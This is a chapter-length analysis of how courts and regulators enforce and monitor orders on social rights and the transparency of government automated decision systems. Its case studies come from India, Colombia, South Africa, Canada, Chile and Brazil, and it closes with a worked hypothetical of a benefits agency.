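A court's declaration that an agency has violated one of these rights is rarely enough, unless the agency has a record of complying promptly. A judge who is unsure which remedy to order can start with the lighter one and set a date on which a heavier one will replace it.

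A court should order a system switched off when its purpose is unlawful, as with the kinds of social scoring the EU has banned, because no repair would make it lawful. A court should also do so when the owner has had a fair chance to show how the system works and how often it is wrong, and can't.

Before making such an order, the judge should consider its immediate effects. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch program that combined data from many public bodies to flag people for possible benefit fraud. The court held that the legislation behind the program breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the program assessed risk. Benefits could still be paid without SyRI's flags, but switching off the software that approves SASSA's grants would stop the payments unless the judge ordered SASSA to keep paying existing recipients in the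 meantime.

The imaginary city could return to its old housing list within days, which would move the woman in 610th place back to 40th. A judge could reasonably suspend the software while the city looks for a reason for the 15-point deduction. But the suspension should be short, because some families who rose when the city introduced the software would fall back, and they may need housing as urgently as she does.

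## Making sure the order is carried out

If a judge suspends the city's housing software, somebody has to check that the staff went back to the old list. In an ordinary lawsuit the winner checks, and returns to court if the loser ignores the order. That works for a debt or a missing document, but it works badly when an agency has to repair a database over two years, because the claimants can't see what the agency is doing and may no longer have a lawyer. After the Supreme Court of India ruled on the blinking test, it left the monitoring to one of the defendants, and the regulators turned the court's instructions into vague advice.

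Courts have organised follow-up in several other ways.

| Case | Who watched | What they could do | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to food, India | Two commissioners | Investigate, demand information, recommend orders | 2002 to 2017 |
| Displaced people (T-025) and health (T-760), Colombia | The Constitutional Court's own judges | Hold hearings, set indicators, issue new orders | Since 2004 and 2008 |
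| Social grants (*Black Sash*), South Africa | A panel of experts and the Auditor-General | Examine the agency's plans and report to the court | 2017 to 2018 |
| Farm tenants' land claims (*Mwelase*), South Africa | A special master | Plan the work with the department, under a judge | Since the 2019 ruling |

### A meal that parents can see

The People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), an Indian campaign group, brought the right-to-food case in April 2001. For almost sixteen years the Supreme Court managed it through interim orders, which a court makes while a case is still open. On 28 November 2001 it ordered the states to start serving a cooked midday meal in every government primary school within six months. Each child was to get at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein, on at least 200 days a year.

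Most states missed the deadline. In May 2002 the court appointed two former senior civil servants, N. C. Saxena and S. R. Sankaran, as commissioners. They could investigate complaints, demand information from state governments and recommend orders, but they couldn't punish anyone. State governments had reason to answer them because the court had made each state's chief secretary, its top civil servant, responsible for persistent failures. Campaigners in the villages told the commissioners which schools were cooking meals and which were handing out dry grain.

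The commissioners' reports compared the states with one another, which embarrassed the slowest. In April 2004 the court set a new deadline of 1 September and dealt with problems that nobody had foreseen in 2001. It told the central government to help pay for kitchens. It told the states to give preference to Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, when hiring cooks, and to serve meals in drought areas through the summer holidays. By 2006 tens of millions more children were getting a school meal.

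A parent can tell whether a child has had lunch, so the commissioners had millions of potential informants. Some AI rights can be checked the same way. A claimant knows whether she received a letter explaining the decision, and a charity can collect and compare these letters. But she can't see how often the software is wrong about other people, so enforcing accuracy this way would also require an auditor.

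The case ended because Parliament passed the National Food Security Act of 2013, which entitled up to 75 per cent of the rural population and 50 per cent of the urban population to cheap grain, and wrote school meals into law. Some poor families became entitled to less grain than before. The court had protected 35 kilos a month for each family that officials classed as poor. The Act kept that right only for the poorest group and gave most eligible households 5 kilos per person, or 25 kilos for a family of five.

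In February 2017 the court closed the case and told anyone with a further complaint to start a new one. The commissioners' work stopped, and the Act's state food commissions were supposed to take over. That July, in a separate case about drought, the court found that several states still hadn't set theirs up.

By then ration shops were checking recipients against Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database. In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after the authorities cancelled her family's ration card, which was not linked to Aadhaar. Her family said she had starved, and officials blamed malaria. Her mother later petitioned the Supreme Court, alleging that the authorities had cancelled about 30 million cards. The commissioners might not have prevented any of this, but people had been able to report such problems to them. Courts should probably not stop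 supervising a benefit while the state is changing how it is delivered.

### Judges who kept the case

In January 2004 Colombia's Constitutional Court had 108 tutela files before it, from about 1,150 families whom the armed conflict had driven from their homes. In T-025 it declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", a label that Colombian judges use when a failure of the whole state violates many people's rights, rather than just ordering aid for those families and waiting for more to file. The court considered how many people were affected, how long the authorities had failed to act, how many public bodies would have to cooperate on a solution, and what would happen to the courts if everyone in the same position filed a tutela.

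The judges gave the government deadlines to work out what its policy on displaced people would cost and to guarantee them a minimum level of protection, and then kept the case open. They held public hearings at which ministers had to answer in front of organisations of displaced people. In 2009 the court set up a special chamber of three judges to continue this supervision permanently.

Much of the work went into deciding what to measure. In 2006 the judges found the government's long first reports of little use for judging progress. The reports listed money spent and people served, which can both rise while families still live under plastic sheeting. In 2007 and 2008 the court adopted indicators of "effective enjoyment", which measure whether a displaced family has, for example, a decent home. A commission of academics and civil society organisations ran its own national surveys, so the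 court didn't have to rely on the government's figures.

The follow-up led to separate orders on displaced women, children, Indigenous peoples, Afro-Colombian communities and people with disabilities. In 2011 Congress passed a law on victims of the conflict, which created a Victims Unit to register people and pay them aid and compensation. In 2016 the court found enough progress to loosen its supervision of parts of the policy, but not enough to lift the declaration, which was still in force in 2024, twenty years after the ruling.

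The court used the same method on health in T-760 of 2008, although it avoided the label. It joined 22 tutelas and ordered the government to give people in the subsidised health scheme the same benefits as people who pay contributions from their wages, which the government finished doing in 2012. Tutelas over health care fell from about 143,000 in 2008 to fewer than 100,000 in 2010, then rose above 200,000 in 2019. One reason for the rise is that the government and the insurers disagree about how much money the larger package of benefits needs.

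A second special chamber has spent years on that disagreement. In January 2025 it found that the government was paying insurers too little per member and ordered the health ministry to review the amount. In March 2026 the opposition politician Jorge Robledo drew up a formal complaint about President Petro's handling of the health system, citing the chamber's orders from 2016, 2021 and 2023 to argue that the shortage of money surprised nobody (Robledo, 2026). He is a political opponent and chose his evidence accordingly, but anyone who wants to hold the government to account can use the same dated findings.

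The disadvantage of court supervision is that the court has no obvious way to end it. In cases that have lasted eighteen or twenty-two years, the judges have changed several times, and each new group has had to learn the subject. The government may relax its efforts once the case is closed, but while it stays open, ministers can come to treat reporting to the court as routine paperwork.

### Experts for the grants, a special master for the land

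South Africa's Constitutional Court learned the danger of ending supervision too early. When it suspended its ruling against the social grants contract, it also required the social security agency, SASSA, to report on finding a replacement. In November 2015 SASSA told the court that it would pay the grants itself from April 2017, and the judges relied on that promise and ended their supervision. By April 2016 officials knew that SASSA couldn't do it, but they didn't tell the court, and by early 2017 the payments were at risk.

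Black Sash, a human rights organisation, went to court. On 17 March 2017 the judges extended the payment company's contract for a year and resumed their supervision, with more safeguards than before. SASSA and the minister had to report every three months under oath. The court would choose a panel of independent lawyers and technical experts from names the parties suggested, and the panel and the Auditor-General would evaluate the reports together. The court also barred the payment company from using recipients' personal data to market loans, airtime or anything else to them.

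Unlike the judges, the panel's members understood payment systems and could tell the court when a timetable was unrealistic. The handover still took longer than a year, and the court allowed the old company to keep paying people in cash for six more months. The Post Office took over much of the work during 2018. A system failure that July delayed many payments, but the old company left at the end of September and the grants continued.

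The court also ordered the minister, Bathabile Dlamini, to pay a fifth of the campaigners' legal costs herself. It made the order in September 2018, after a retired judge held an inquiry into her conduct. In 2022 a criminal court convicted her of perjury for lying to the inquiry. Most officials probably noticed, but no later court seems to have gone so far with SASSA. When Twala ordered plans for the SRD grant in 2025, he left it to the campaigners to assess them and return to court if they were dissatisfied.

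*Mwelase* (2019) concerned labour tenants, who work on a farm in exchange for a place to live, graze cattle and grow food. A 1996 law let them claim the land they lived on if they applied by March 2001. More than fifteen years later, the land reform department had left thousands of claims untouched and couldn't reliably say how many. The Land Claims Court had tried ordering the department to report on the claims, but it couldn't do so accurately because it had lost track of its own files.

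In December 2016 the Land Claims Court therefore decided to appoint a special master, an independent person who would work on the problem for the court. The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned that decision because it thought the judges were taking over the department's job. The Constitutional Court restored it in August 2019. Justice Edwin Cameron, for the majority, reasoned that the department's collapse, not a wish for power, had forced the courts into this position. The special master would work out with the department how many staff and how much money the claims needed, set yearly targets, and submit the plan to the Land Claims Court, which would make the final decision. The court appointed Richard Levin, a professor and former senior official. Years later the department was still working through the backlog.

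If an agency had wrongly refused benefits for years, a court would be in much the same position as the Land Claims Court. The agency might have to reopen, say, 50,000 old refusals, some with missing files and some involving people who had since moved. A panel of experts could judge the agency's plan for doing this. But if the agency couldn't write a plan or find the files, the court would need someone to work inside the agency and help.

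### The standards that followed the CoronApp ruling

Of the rulings on AI rights, Colombia's T-067 has come closest to fully testing how courts follow up on their orders. On 26 February 2025, according to OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*, the Constitutional Court ordered the release of CoronApp's source code. It also gave public bodies six months from notification to write minimum transparency standards for all automated decision systems the state uses.

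Two public watchdogs, the inspector general's office (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman's office (Defensoría del Pueblo), issued the standards on 30 September 2025 as *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025), or Directive 007. The Agencia Nacional Digital, which had refused Juan Carlos Upegui the code, gave them technical support. Directive 007 covers nearly every public body and private firms that perform public functions. It applies to any system that uses AI, any software that assists or replaces an official's judgment, and any app that tracks people the way CoronApp did.

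Every body with such a system must publish nine facts on its website and update them each year:

- the system's name, its purpose, the official task it serves and whether it is in use
- whether it uses personal data, and what types of data it processes
- who developed it
- whom to contact to object to a decision, and whom to contact for information

Stricter duties apply to sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit or a job, predicting fraud or crime, building profiles of people, inferring emotions, diagnosing illness, or serving children and people with disabilities. For these uses, the public body must also publish, among other things, the factors the system considers, why the body needs automation, where the training data came from and how someone can ask for a review. Before using the system, it must analyse the likely risks and biases and publish at least the main findings,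 but later audits are optional.

Anyone may ask for more information. The directive refers to the 30 days that Colombian law allows for answering consultations, but the same law normally allows only ten days for requests for documents or information, so an official asked for source code may not have the full 30 days.

In a few places the directive is weaker than the ruling it carries out. The court had required an agency that withholds information to prove a harm that is present, probable and specific. Article 19 accepts harm that is "present or future", which makes it easier for an official to withhold information because of a hypothetical attack. Article 17 lets the agency choose, case by case, between disclosing the code and giving a meaningful explanation. It mentions the harm test as a way to choose, but a hurried official could read it as permission to send the explanation every time.

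People who receive code must sign a promise not to sell it, use it to cause damage, or "reproduce, distribute or present" it as their own. If officials take that to ban all copying, a researcher couldn't publish a faulty line she found. That would also be an odd condition for the Android version of CoronApp, which has an open-source licence.

### What a foundation asked for

Before commenting on the draft, the Colombian digital rights foundation Karisma had studied Sisbén, the state's system for sorting households into four groups that affect their access to social programmes. The sorting formula is secret. Karisma's *Comentarios* calls the draft complete and potentially useful but makes seven objections, some of which the final text meets.

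The draft's first principle was copyright, which Karisma thought perverse after officials had used copyright to refuse Upegui. The final version drops it. The draft also required explanations only once a system was in operation and only for the people it affected, which would have left out journalists. The final version removes both limits. Safeguards such as an impact analysis were optional in the draft, but the final version makes the analysis compulsory for the sensitive uses. Karisma also wanted precise clauses for contracts with suppliers, who often claim that the agency must answer requests instead of them. The final version only requires public bodies to include clauses that "urge" suppliers to hand over the information.

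Karisma's main objection was that the draft held no one responsible for disobeying it. The final text still includes no sanctions. The watchdogs will offer training and technical help, support people who think a system has violated their rights, and set up a monitoring group. The Procuraduría can discipline officials, and existing law treats ignoring a request as misconduct. The directive would be more effective if it reminded officials of that law, as Karisma had asked.

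Karisma also suggested that the Constitutional Court check compliance itself, by holding technical sessions where the responsible bodies make direct commitments. This matters because in Colombia the judge who first heard a tutela usually checks compliance with the final ruling. For T-067, that is the judge who turned Upegui down because the matter seemed too technical.

### The first year

Each body must fill in an annual survey between 5 September and 5 February, and the watchdogs must publish the results on 5 or 6 March. The first results were therefore due in March 2026. Those results, and confirmation that Upegui received CoronApp's code, may exist, but both are hard to find. Although the ruling was about making information available to the public, a member of the public would struggle to find out whether the state had obeyed it.

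Some bodies did act. On 30 March 2026 the central bank, the Banco de la República, posted a list of its systems, the *Inventario de transparencia algorítmica*, and cited the directive as the reason. The Agency for Territorial Renewal, which works in the areas worst affected by the conflict, issued its own transparency declaration on automated decision systems, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* (2026).

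*Caracterización de 125 Chatbots en el Sector Público Colombiano* (Castellanos-Sánchez, 2025), a study by a law student, provides the best early measurement. It examined the chatbots that Colombian public bodies use, which made up 125 of the 400 automated systems that researchers had identified by May 2025. About a third of the chatbots used AI, and the others followed scripts. Some 91 per cent collected personal data. Only 16 per cent had public information on how much the state had invested, and only 11 per cent had information in the state's procurement database.

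She also compared one of them, Bogotá's Chatico, with the directive's requirements. It met 56 per cent of them, partly met 11 per cent and failed 33 per cent, which fits five, one and three of the nine facts that every body must publish. The study is dated 26 November 2025, only eight weeks after the directive, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a judgment of the city. The percentages also count every item equally, although a missing contact for objections hurts a resident more than a missing description of the data types. Chatico was one of the more useful chatbots. The city used it to let residents comment on its development plan and then told each of them what had come of their comments.

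Castellanos-Sánchez asks whether the country needs 125 separate chatbots, and points to Argentina, where one chatbot, TINA, is the official channel for many state bodies. A single system would be much easier to supervise, but a mistake in it would affect all its users.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has had similar rules for longer. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. The Colombian court used Canada as an example in T-067, and Directive 007 borrows Canada's definition of an automated decision system.

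A Canadian department must fill in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it starts using a system. The resulting score puts the system on one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and Level IV covers decisions with severe and lasting effects. The duties increase with the level. Software may decide alone on Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision on Levels III and IV. Independent experts must review every system above Level I.

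| | Colombia's Directive 007 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Nearly all public bodies, and firms with public functions | Federal departments |
| Before use | Impact analysis for listed sensitive uses, in no set form | Scored questionnaire for every covered system |
| Human decision | The body publishes what human review there is | Compulsory on Levels III and IV |
| Systems already in use | Covered | Exempt at first |
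| If a body disobeys | No sanction named | The Treasury Board, which oversees departments' spending, may impose measures |

The levels avoid a problem with a fixed list, which would put the same duties on a chatbot for rubbish collection and a program that refuses visas. But the department does its own scoring and decides whether the directive applies at all. The immigration department said the directive didn't cover Chinook, a tool that helps officers process visa applications in bulk, because it didn't make or recommend decisions. Lawyers for refused applicants disagreed. The public register of AI systems that the government opened in November 2025 listed more than 400, but departments had published far fewer assessments. Many of those systems don't decide anything about people, so the gap doesn't prove a breach, but outsiders can't easily tell which systems should have had an assessment.

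### Court or agency

A court can monitor compliance with its order itself, with help from experts, or leave that to a regulator. The main argument for the court is its power. It can call a minister to a hearing, find her in contempt or make her pay costs, and it doesn't depend on her for its budget. Karisma's complaint about Directive 007 amounts to saying that nobody with that kind of power is monitoring compliance. The inspector general could use more of its powers than it has promised to, but it would be enforcing standards that it wrote with the help of the losing defendant.

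The case for an agency is that it can inspect systems nobody has sued over. Chile's transparency council, a modest example, inspected public bodies whose automated systems influence access to subsidies, benefits and services. According to the Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), the inspectors read the websites of bodies with a special section on algorithms and sent other bodies requests for information. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) reports that one health office answered after the legal deadline and that five institutions gave incomplete answers, including the public health insurer and the institute that pays state pensions. The council could do this without a claimant, a trial or an expert panel, and Chilean law lets it have the head of an agency fined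 part of their salary. A request under a false or ordinary name would be a harder test, since officials tend to take more care when they know the council is asking.

An agency is also likely to have engineers, or to be able to hire some, and it will keep working on the subject after the case closes. Its weakness is that the government sets its budget and often appoints its head, so it may be stricter with companies than with ministries. The Dutch data protection authority has been tough on Uber, but a regulator that embarrassed the tax office every year might have its budget cut.

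These considerations suggest that the regulator should collect the facts, while the court keeps the case open for a fixed period and steps in if the results are poor. The judge could order the imaginary benefits agency, which wrongly refuses 500 people out of 10,000 a month, to cut the share of wrong refusals from 5 per cent to 1 per cent within a year. Every three months an auditor from the regulator would re-decide 600 randomly chosen refusals. She would find about 30 mistakes if nothing had improved and about six if the agency had reached the target. Chance might make her find 22 instead of 30, or ten instead of six, but it would very rarely make the two cases look alike.

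The judge can also set in advance when supervision will end, for example after four audits in a row with fewer than 12 mistakes. The agency then knows supervision won't go on forever, and claimants know it won't end on a promise alone. In 2015 SASSA only had to announce a plan for supervision to end, but under a rule like this it would first have had to pay grants successfully for a year. The count should start again if the agency replaces the software, because the earlier audits measured a different system.

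When an order requires only a single letter or document, the judge can set a deadline and a daily penalty, as the court in Amsterdam did with Uber. The measures above aren't worth the trouble in such cases.

### When reports replace reform

An agency under supervision soon learns what its supervisor likes to read. It can easily hold training sessions, form committees and write new policies, then report all this truthfully without having helped anyone. Colombia's judges ran into this problem in the reports on displaced people and changed the indicators used to measure progress.

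Registers of algorithms have the same weakness. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, counted 83 worldwide, 75 of them active. They most often list a system's name, purpose, responsible office, technique and data sources. They tend to leave out its cost, how the state bought it, whether anyone audited it, its results and its effect on people. Directive 007's nine facts have the same gaps. A body with a sensitive system must publish any audit it carries out, but it doesn't have to carry one out. The annual survey follows the same headings, so the benefits agency could answer every question correctly and still wrongly refuse 500 people a month.

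A judge or inspector can usually get behind this kind of report with one more question.

| What the agency reports | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| It trained 400 members of staff | How many wrong refusals they corrected before and after the training |
| It published a contact for objections | How many people used it, how long they waited and how many decisions changed |
| It uses no automated systems | A list of its contractors and what their software does |
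| It needs another six months | What it finished in the last six, and what it will do for claimants in the meantime |

The third question matters at the Victims Unit, the agency that came out of the follow-up to T-025. On 30 June 2026, its internal control office published a review of the unit's use of AI. According to UARIV (2026), the office wrote to two departments in May. One never answered, and the other, which runs the unit's computers, replied that it had no AI projects apart from the Microsoft chatbot that came with its office software.

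The same reply mentions that another directorate had been introducing AI with the contractor that runs the unit's service for the public, and was about to present what it had learned. Departments and contractors also had ideas for using AI in "valoración", the assessment of people's claims to be recognised as victims, and several of those ideas were still being analysed or tested. When asked what rules it had for AI, the computer department cited its general policies on information security, personal data and project management.

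The reply isn't dishonest, and the unit had started to gather its AI projects under one manager. But a survey form sent only to the computer department would probably have listed only one chatbot. The review's list of applicable rules includes the national AI policy and an ethics guide but omits Directive 007, which the watchdogs had issued nine months earlier. If the unit decides to assess victims' claims with AI, it will have to publish the factors the system considers and analyse the risks before anyone uses it. Someone outside the unit should ask for that analysis before the first displaced family is refused.

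## Judging whether enforcement worked and for whom

An agency can obey an order fully and change very little, and a lawsuit can do some good even if the claimants lose. *The impact of public interest litigation* (Langford, 2022) therefore separates compliance, meaning that the defendant did what the order required, from impact, meaning everything the litigation brought about, including unintended harm. Johannesburg won the *Mazibuko* case, so it had no order to obey, but it conceded that the residents had been right to question the design of its water policy and later changed the policy. Officials can also obey an order by taking staff or money away from people who needed them more. Neither term specifies who gained, so researchers have had to study that separately.

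### Whether governments obey

Most studies of whether authorities obey court rulings cover famous cases, which reporters and campaigners are watching. Costa Rica offers better evidence about ordinary cases because its constitutional court, a chamber of the Supreme Court nicknamed Sala IV, hears thousands of small claims against public bodies and began tracking what happened to its orders. Between October 2009 and October 2010, the authorities carried out 931 of 2,355 rulings, or 39.5 per cent, according to The Tico Times' *Sala IV rulings not being enforced* (2011).

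The court's president, Ana Virginia Calzada, thought the figure misleading. When the education ministry makes a bad decision, many of its employees sue over it, and each suit adds another disobeyed ruling to the total. She said compliance was high when that ministry was excluded. Her point is reasonable as a measure of how many agencies disobey, but each of those employees had won a ruling that was not obeyed. A monitor could avoid this dispute by publishing both the number of disobeyed rulings and the number of agency decisions behind them.

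Eduardo Vargas, who uses a wheelchair, won a ruling in March 2007 that ordered the culture ministry to build access ramps at all its museums. The court warned the minister that she could go to jail. Almost four years later the ministry had still not fully complied, and Vargas had given up. One museum had a movable ramp that staff put out and took away when they chose. A monitor who checked only whether the museum had a ramp would have recorded a success.

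Ignoring an order from Sala IV carries up to two years in prison, and the court can have an agency's budget frozen, as it has done to a few municipalities. But it had no staff to follow up thousands of cases, so it relied on the people who won them to report whether agencies had complied. Publicity was an inexpensive substitute for staff. *A public strategy for compliance monitoring* (Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell) found that agencies acted faster on orders the court issued just after it had publicised its monitoring. The study looked at routine claims from a short period, so a change in the kind of case is unlikely to explain the difference. It measured speed, though, and an agency that is embarrassed the first time may get used to it.

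Langford quotes a simple rule from the political scientist Daniel Brinks that fits these findings. A defendant complies if

C_c < C_d

where C_c is the cost of complying and C_d is the cost of defying the court. The costs include money, political trouble and how officials feel about breaking the law. Publicity raises C_d, and so do fines. In a sample of Argentine health judgments, Paola Bergallo found that defendants carried out a quarter of them only after a court had fined someone.

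Small orders have a low C_c. Studies cited by Langford, of Argentine courts and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, found that defendants quickly carried out compensation and other individual orders, while structural orders lagged. A court that judged itself by its compliance rate would therefore have a reason to order less. An order's strength alone doesn't predict its result. According to Langford, the case studies he co-edited (Langford, Rodríguez-Garavito and Rossi (2017), in *Case Studies*) suggest that a weak remedy can achieve more if it draws the government into talks, while a group that faces strong prejudice may need a strong remedy.

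Some governments simply refuse. ESCR-Net's *Submission to the call for inputs on legal enforcement of ESC rights* (2026) describes several:

- **Argentina.** In March 2026 an appeal court confirmed that the government must restore university salaries and student scholarships, as a statute required. The congressional budget office had put the cost at 0.23 per cent of GDP. The government still refused, because it has a policy of running no deficit.
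- **Kenya.** In 2022 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered compensation and the return of land to the Ogiek, an Indigenous people of the Mau Forest. The next year the government evicted more than 700 Ogiek families. In December 2025 the court found that it had not paid a single shilling.
- **Mexico.** After a mine spilled about 40 million litres of acidified copper sulphate into two rivers in 2014, a remediation programme promised 37 water treatment plants. Only six exist, and none reliably removes heavy metals.

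In an earlier Kenyan case, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights made seven recommendations in favour of the Endorois, another Indigenous community. After more than sixteen years, the government had fully carried out only one, registering the community's welfare committee. It had not returned the land. Brinks's inequality would have predicted that registering the committee would be the recommendation the government carried out.

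ESCR-Net's members work on these cases and chose them to illustrate failure, so the cases don't show how common refusal is. Sala IV's count does measure this, but mostly for small claims. ESCR-Net also recommends strong sanctions and public funds set aside for carrying out human rights judgments. The sanctions would raise the cost of defying a judgment (C_d) and the funds would lower the cost of complying (C_c), so combining them seems like the right approach.

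### Whether anyone's life changed

In 2017 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on the deaths of more than 4,770 Wayuu children in La Guajira, a dry northern region, from causes linked to malnutrition. It declared an unconstitutional state of affairs that will end when the region's rate of such deaths falls to the national average, a test officials can't meet with paperwork. According to ESCR-Net, a citizens' report in 2022 put the region's rate at more than seven times that average. Agencies nevertheless kept reporting how much food they had delivered. In 2023 the court found that they had generally complied with one of its orders, to publicise the judgment in the Wayuu language.

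*Radical Deprivation on Trial* (Rodríguez-Garavito and Rodríguez-Franco, 2015) compares Colombia's T-025 ruling on displaced people with other rulings, including those on health care and overcrowded prisons, to find out what makes a ruling matter. In the 1998 prison ruling, the court issued a strong order giving the government four years to carry out a plan for new and refurbished prisons, but it left monitoring to other bodies. In 2013 it had to declare the prisons unconstitutional again. The court kept overseeing the displacement case itself and got much more done.

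Cruz Rodríguez (2019) similarly finds that Colombian agencies are more likely to carry out structural orders if the court monitors them intensively than if it monitors them moderately or laxly. Intensive monitoring also draws more people into the process. Sandra Botero's book *Courts that Matter* compares eight cases from Argentina and Colombia and adds some from India. Review of Democracy's *When Do Courts Matter?* (2025) highlights two rulings from the book that changed little, an Argentine one on the survival of Indigenous communities in Chaco and a Colombian one on environmental damage in Cúcuta. Neither had sustained monitoring or organised activists behind it.

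The cases are few, and they differ in more than monitoring. Prisoners are unpopular almost everywhere, whereas displaced families had organisations, foreign donors and some public sympathy. A court may also choose to keep monitoring the cases where it expects progress. Monitoring probably helps, since the mechanism is easy to see, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

Rodríguez-Garavito and Rodríguez-Franco also count effects that no court order required. Casla, Ponce and colleagues (2025), in *Litigation on the Progressive Realisation of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, set out a grid based on this approach. Effects can be direct or indirect, and material (a new policy), political (pressure on ministers, or people organising) or symbolic (the public comes to see a misfortune as a violation of rights). The Corte Constitucional's *Resumen Proceso de Seguimiento 10 anos* (2024),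 citing an earlier book by Rodríguez-Garavito and Rodríguez-Franco, reports that after T-025 the national council responsible for displaced people started meeting again and agencies collected better data.

A government can't send aid to displaced families it has never counted, so everything else depended on better data. But council meetings don't feed those families, and Sur's *Persistencia del Estado de Cosas Inconstitucional en el caso del desplazamiento forzado* reports that a 2023 survey still found very high monetary poverty among them. It seems fair to record indirect effects separately and to ask, some years later, which of them led to anything a family would notice.

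The most reliable numbers come from American schools. All fifty state constitutions mention education, and from the 1970s some state courts ruled that unequal school funding violated them while others didn't, which gave researchers a comparison group. According to Langford, Christopher Berry's study of all states between 1970 and 2003 found that a ruling for the plaintiffs raised state funding by about $450 per pupil, roughly 14 per cent of the average. Inequality in funding fell by about 16 per cent, and most of the gain went to poor districts.

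It was harder to show whether the children learned more. *The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes* (Jackson, Johnson and Persico, 2016) followed children into adulthood and used the timing of court-ordered reforms to estimate the effects of spending. Spending 10 per cent more in each of a child's twelve school years led to about a third of a year more education and about 7 per cent higher wages, with larger effects for poor children. An evaluation five years after the rulings would have found little beyond the higher spending.

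In 2008 Gauri and Brinks published a study of social rights litigation in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. They concluded that litigation as a whole might well have averted thousands of deaths and improved millions of lives, even though many cases changed nothing. A few rulings, like the one on nevirapine, produce most of the benefit, so the share of cases that succeed is a poor guide to what courts achieve.

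### Who gained

Landau (2012) did extensive fieldwork in Colombia and concludes in *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* that social rights rulings mostly helped the middle and upper classes. One reason is that courts like to be popular, and mortgage subsidies for homeowners are popular. The other is that courts prefer individual orders, which help whoever sued, and orders blocking cuts, which help whoever already gets the benefit. Stopping a reform of civil servants' pensions, for example, does nothing for a street vendor who has no pension. Landau found that structural orders were the most likely to reach the poor, although he accepts that they will fail in many political settings and may demand more than courts can manage.

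He also concedes in a footnote that the poor may still have gained. A few poor people who won might be better off than if courts had left policy to politicians, and lawsuits can change policy indirectly. He claims that scholars had oversold social rights as a way to transform society.

Colombia's tutela gives people cheap access to the courts, but that alone doesn't ensure that everyone entitled to a benefit gets it. People have used the tutela to claim the benefits due to victims of the armed conflict, but *Challenges to Embedding* points out that many poor Colombians can't document that they are victims, and the state sees them as merely poor. By contrast, when the court's health ruling, T-760, led the government to equalise benefits between the two insurance schemes, people in the subsidised scheme gained whether or not they had sued.

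The most heated argument is about medicines in Brazil, where the constitution guarantees a right to health and judges routinely order the public health service to supply whatever a doctor has prescribed. *Judicialização da política pública de assistência farmacêutica e eqüidade* (Chieffi and Barata, 2009) found that, in such suits in São Paulo in 2006, about 73 per cent of the patients came from the three least vulnerable groups of neighbourhoods and 47 per cent had their prescription from a private doctor. Octavio Ferraz argued in the same year that the suits were probably worsening inequality, because the money for these medicines comes out of a budget that serves everyone.

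Biehl, Socal and Amon's *The Judicialization of Health and the Quest for State Accountability* (2016) examined a sample of 1,262 lawsuits for medicines in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Most of the patients were poor and older, lived outside the big cities and relied on lawyers provided by the state. Most of the medicines were already on the government's lists.

Both studies can be right about the places they examined. Free lawyers change who sues, but what people sue for also matters. A patient who sues for a listed medicine is enforcing a commitment the state has already made, while a patient who wins an expensive unlisted drug may be taking money from others. In *Health Rights Litigation and Access to Medicines*, Norheim and Wilson (2014) classified 37 successful claims in Costa Rica by medical priority and found that one was for a high-priority treatment and 26 were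 for low-priority or experimental treatments.

In *The Law's Majestic Equality?* (2012), Brinks and Gauri estimated what share of the people who benefited from litigation were poor and compared it with the share of poor people in the population. If 40 per cent of a country is poor and 60 per cent of the beneficiaries are, litigation there counts as pro-poor. By this measure, litigation was pro-poor in India and South Africa, neutral in Brazil and Indonesia, and sharply anti-poor in Nigeria.

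Brinks and Gauri's results contradict Landau less than they seem to. They counted everyone a ruling reached, including people who benefited when a policy changed, so one large case about school meals outweighs thousands of individual suits. Like Landau, they found that rulings which apply broadly do more for the poor than individual ones. They do refute the idea that courts always favour the better off. Their estimates of who benefited necessarily involve some guesswork, and the effects of particular rulings are still disputed. In 2018 *Realizing the Fundamental Right to Health through Litigation* noted that scholars did not yet have adequate tools to determine the impact of T-760.

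### What this predicts for AI rights

A right to an explanation, like an individual lawsuit, depends on the affected person to act. She has to know that software was involved and that she may ask about it, write the request, understand the answer and then contest the decision. People with lawyers, unions or skill at writing official letters will do this more often. Free help could change that, as it seems to have done in Rio Grande do Sul, so this prediction depends partly on whether legal aid covers such requests.

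Disclosing how a whole system works can help people who never ask for information, but only if others act on what is disclosed. For example, publishing the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks eligibility for Spain's electricity discount, will help applicants only if a group like Civio finds a mistake in the code and the ministry then fixes it.

Officials may also obey court orders less in AI rights cases than in social rights cases. Langford notes that officials are more likely to obey an order about a violation that everyone can see, and wrong refusals by a computer are nearly invisible.

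The imaginary benefits agency refuses 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them wrongly. Its poorest claimants receive 6,000 of the refusals and, at the same error rate, 300 of the wrong ones. A judge orders the agency to describe all its automated systems on its website, answer requests for explanations within 30 days, and have a person review any refusal if the claimant asks. A year later, 1 per cent of the poorest claimants who are refused ask for a review each month, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

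| Measure | Before the order | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Systems disclosed | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Requests answered within 30 days | 40 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Reviews carried out on request | None | All 260 a month |
| Wrong refusals | 500 a month | 500 a month |
| Wrong refusals reversed, poorest claimants | None | 6 of 300 |
| Wrong refusals reversed, other claimants | None | 24 of 200 |

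Compliance looks excellent in the top three rows, but the rest show that 470 people a month still go without money they are owed. The poorest claimants suffer 60 per cent of the mistakes and get 20 per cent of the corrections, so the order is anti-poor by Brinks and Gauri's test.

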